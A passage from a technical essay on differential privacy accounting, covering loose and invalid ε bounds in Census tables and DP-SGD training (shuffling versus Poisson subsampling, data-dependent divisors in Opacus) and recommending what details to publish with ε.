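Su and colleagues present the exact guarantee as curves. For a single value to compare, we can treat the noise as continuous Gaussian noise and apply Balle and Wang's exact condition, which gives an ε of about 24.5 at the same δ. Su and colleagues' formula puts the difference between whole-number and continuous noise far below one part in a trillion for variances of 2 or more, though they emphasise that the two behave differently. The smallest variance in the allocation above is 2.5, so nearly all the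 slack must come from the conversion.

The published tables are the same whether the Bureau reports a bound of 26.34 or 24.5, so an attacker can learn the same amount from them. For an attacker who knows everyone else's record, sees all the noisy counts and wants to tell which of two possible records a person has, the best attack has a true positive rate of about 80% at a 1% false positive rate.

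Su and colleagues also calculate that the Bureau could have reduced the noise variances by 15.08% to 24.82% while keeping "nearly the same level of privacy protection". That level is the nominal guarantee, and tables with less noise would have revealed more. The same attacker's true positive rate would have been about 86% if the Bureau had cut every variance by 15.08%, and about 90% if it had cut every variance by 24.82%. In return, researchers would have had more accurate data, which Su and colleagues illustrate with a study of earnings and education whose results are less distorted when there is less noise.

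However, tighter privacy accounting might not have led the Bureau to use less noise. According to Abowd and colleagues, the policy committee generally set a minimum accuracy and then tried to minimize the privacy budget. Under that rule, the accuracy target determines the noise, and a tighter conversion would only have lowered the published ε.

### Shuffled batches reported as Poisson samples

Developers who use DP-SGD commonly shuffle the data but report the ε for Poisson subsampling. Shuffling is faster, and its fixed batch sizes suit the hardware better. Abadi and colleagues described this mismatch in 2016. They shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

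A small example illustrates why the difference matters. Suppose that a hospital has four patients and trains on two batches of two. Every patient's gradient is −1 except Alice's, which is +1. In the neighbouring dataset, a blank record whose gradient is always zero takes her place. (For Poisson subsampling, this relation gives the same ε as adding or removing a record.) Before noise, the sums of the shuffled batches are:

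| Dataset | Batch without the differing record | Batch with it |
|---|---|---|
| With Alice | −2 | 0 |
| With the blank record | −2 | −1 |

The blank record takes a place that another patient would have filled, so its batch stands out even though the record contributes nothing. The attacker knows that exactly one batch is unusual and only has to decide whether it is 1 or 2 above the other. Under Poisson subsampling, a blank record displaces no other patient and has no effect on its batch, so an attacker who sees one high batch has to consider that noise alone may have produced it.

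With many batches and little noise, ε depends heavily on whether batches are formed by Poisson subsampling or by shuffling. In *How Private is DP-SGD?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed that for one epoch of 100,000 steps with σ = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the exact ε is at most 3 with Poisson subsampling and at least 14.45 with shuffling.

A simple attack accounts for both numbers. The attacker guesses "in" if any batch is above a threshold, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the level expected for Alice's batch. The true positive rate is about 3.4 in a million under either method, but the false positive rates differ:

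- With Poisson subsampling, any of the 100,000 batches can cause a false positive if its noise exceeds seven standard deviations. The total probability is about 1.3 in ten million.
- With shuffling, the only likely false positive comes from the one batch with the blank record, which would also need noise of seven standard deviations. The probability is about 1.3 in a trillion.

The value of ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate) is about 3 for Poisson subsampling and 14.4 for shuffling. The gap of about 11.5 is ln 100,000, because shuffling removes the 100,000 chances of a false alarm.

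Chua and colleagues also prove that shuffling never gives a worse guarantee than processing the records in a fixed order. In a fixed order, the attacker knows which batch contains Alice's record, so one epoch reveals as much about her as a single noisy number. Balle and Wang's condition then gives an ε of 14.45. This is an upper bound for shuffling, and it matches the lower bound to two decimal places. In this example, shuffling Alice's record into one of 100,000 batches barely lowers ε at this δ.

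The comparison is less one-sided at other settings. Shuffling has the smaller δ when ε is large enough, and the gap in ε is widest when the noise is low. The example also uses data chosen to help the attacker.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested whether the problem appears with ordinary datasets and settings from published models. They planted gradients, trained with shuffled batches and converted the attack's error rates into lower bounds on ε with 95% confidence. For the strongest attacker, who could plant the most gradients, the lower bound reached about four times the claimed ε.

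They also tested a weaker attacker on a small image classifier trained on photographs of clothing, with a claimed ε of 1.0. The lower bound on ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Smaller batches let the Poisson accountant reach the same ε with less noise, and shuffling gives the least protection when there is little noise.

Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly. One variant shuffles only part of the data at a time, and another forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. Annamalai and colleagues found these variants in 2.6% of the public code repositories for non-private training that they examined. Audits with a claimed ε of 0.1 gave lower bounds of 0.29 for the first variant and 1.00 for the second.

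Developers can avoid the mismatch in new models. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run Poisson subsampling on very large datasets. It also proposes a method that assigns each record to one randomly chosen batch per epoch. This method is nearly as easy to run as shuffling, but the batch sizes vary, so a blank record does not displace another record. In the practical settings tested, its guarantee was similar to or better than that of Poisson subsampling.

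### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

Even with correct Poisson subsampling, the last part of a DP-SGD step can invalidate the standard bound. After adding noise to the sum of the gradients, the program divides by the expected batch size, qN, where q is the sampling rate and N is the number of records. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard analysis covers the noisy sum but not this division.

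The omission is harmless if the divisor is a constant. But if the program calculates the divisor from the number of records, adding Alice's record changes it from qN to q(N + 1). The larger divisor shrinks both the gradients and the noise in every coordinate, so an observer can look for Alice's record by measuring the spread of the noise.

When a dataset grows from four records to five, the standard deviation of the noise shrinks by 20%. An observer of a model with 26,010 weights sees 26,010 noisy numbers per step, enough to estimate that standard deviation to within about half a percent, so one step is enough to tell the two datasets apart almost every time. Raising the noise multiplier doesn't help, because the noise still shrinks by 20%.

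Wang and colleagues audited the code of four published training methods, using datasets of four and five images from standard collections and a noise multiplier of 10. All four methods leaked more in a single step than the standard analysis allows. In some cases in the researchers' theoretical comparison, the false positive rate is below 20% at a false negative rate of 50%, although the claimed guarantee puts it above 40%.

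They did not audit large datasets or runs of several steps. For large datasets they calculated guarantees instead, and they call the excess in those cases a potential violation. They assume the observer has extra information about which records are in each batch, so the calculation may overstate the leakage.

A worst-case dataset removes that doubt. If all the records' gradients lie in a single coordinate, the other coordinates contain only noise, and the observer can measure its spread without knowing who is in the batch. For a model with n weights and T steps, the scores with and without Alice form two bell curves whose distance, in standard deviations, is approximately

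√(2nT) · ln(d′/d),

where d is the divisor without Alice and d′ the divisor with her.

The next table applies this to one of Wang and colleagues' settings, with 140,199 records before Alice joins, q = 0.005, σ = 10 and 200 steps. The first row gives the best attack when the divisor is constant, by the central-limit formula. The other rows give the success of measuring the noise:

| Divisor | Without Alice | With Alice | TPR at 1% FPR, 26,010 weights | TPR at 1% FPR, 1,485,217 weights |
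|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 701 | 701 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected batch size | 700.995 | 701 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Expected batch size, rounded down | 700 | 701 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The excess is small when the divisor is the exact expected batch size and very large when that size is rounded. With rounding, both datasets usually have the same divisor, so the standard bound holds. But at about one dataset size in 200, such as 140,199, the additional record raises the divisor by one, and these sizes determine the worst-case guarantee.

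Versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD, divide by the rounded-down expected batch size when the user chooses Poisson subsampling and leaves the default averaging on, according to Wang and colleagues' table of releases. Versions 0.14 and 0.15 used the exact expected size. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* had already audited the rounded version on small datasets and found a lower bound of about 2.5 where Opacus reported about 1.2. The audit found no such gap on large datasets, but its models had few outputs, which gives an observer little noise to measure.

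Versions 0.12 and 0.13 of Opacus divided by the actual number of records in each batch, as one of the four audited methods still does. With that divisor, the noise differs only in steps that use Alice's record. Wang and colleagues found no clear excess for this method on the full set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

The divisor reveals the number of records. An observer who knows everyone else in the dataset can use that number to infer whether Alice is in it, but many developers publish the size of their training set anyway. If neighbouring datasets have the same number of records, as they do when a blank record replaces Alice's, the expected batch size is the same for both, so the standard bound holds again. The mistake is to claim a guarantee for adding or removing a record while calculating the divisor from the record count. A developer can avoid this by choosing the divisor in advance,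 as Chua and colleagues recommend.

### Loose bounds and invalid bounds

The Census Bureau's 26.34 was a true statement about its tables, and so is 24.5. An ε of 3 for the shuffled run was false, because a test exists that violates it. The table lists the revisions for which a specific figure is available:

| Release or training run | Reported ε | Later figure | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
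| Census housing and demographic tables | 26.34 | About 24.5 | Valid but loose |
| 100,000 shuffled steps, σ = 0.4 | 3, if calculated for Poisson subsampling | 14.45 | Invalid |
| Clothing classifier, shuffled batches of 100 | 1.0 | At least 3.46 | Invalid |
| Opacus on small datasets | About 1.2 | At least 2.5 | Invalid |

Tightening a loose bound or correcting an invalid one doesn't change anyone's exposure. A publisher can leave a loose bound in place, since anyone who relies on it has more privacy than it guarantees, but has to withdraw an invalid one, because a regulator may have approved the model, or a patient may have agreed to take part, based on a false guarantee.

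The clothing classifier with batches of 1,000 may well satisfy its claimed ε of 1.0 despite the error in the derivation, but nobody has proved it. Until someone does, its developer needs a bound that covers the training procedure actually used.

For shuffled training, the fixed-order calculation gives an upper bound that the developer can defend today. With Abadi and colleagues' settings of σ = 4, 100 epochs and δ = 10⁻⁵, it treats the run as 100 noisy releases, one per epoch, and gives an ε of 13.2. Their accountant gave 1.26 for Poisson subsampling. The exact value for shuffling could be far below 13.2, and a later proof may lower the bound again.

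One model's published ε may need corrections in both directions. If the developer shuffled the data but used an old accountant that assumed Poisson subsampling, the published ε is too high for Poisson subsampling but may be too low for the actual run. The corrected ε could be higher or lower than the published one.

### What to publish with ε

A bare ε does not let a reader tell which kind of revision has occurred. A publisher can make that possible by stating these details with it:

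| Item | What to state | Why a revision may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Noise multiplier, steps, batch size, divisor and software version, plus anything released without noise | Opacus changed its divisor between versions |
| Sampling | Poisson, shuffled, fixed-size or fixed order, as the program actually ran | The same settings gave 3 or 14.45 |
| Accountant | The method and its final conversion to ε | The Census figure fell because of the conversion |
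| δ | The value used, or the full trade-off curve | A larger δ lowers ε without any change in the release |
| Neighbouring relation | Whether a record is added, removed, swapped or replaced with a blank | The error from the expected batch size disappears if the number of records stays fixed |
| Observer | Whether the bound covers every step or only the final model | A final-model bound does not cover someone who has the checkpoints |

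The Census Bureau published some statistics without noise, including the total population, and excluded them from its privacy accounting. Its ε therefore covers only the privacy loss from the noisy counts.

For the 100-step hospital run without the weight penalty, a complete statement could read: "ε = 1.99 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for adding or removing one patient's record, against an observer who sees every step. We trained for 100 steps on all records with a noise multiplier of 20, divided each noisy sum by a constant chosen in advance, and calculated ε with the exact Gaussian formula." Anyone can repeat that calculation, so if the hospital later reports a different ε, readers can check whether it improved the calculation, corrected an error or changed what the guarantee covers.
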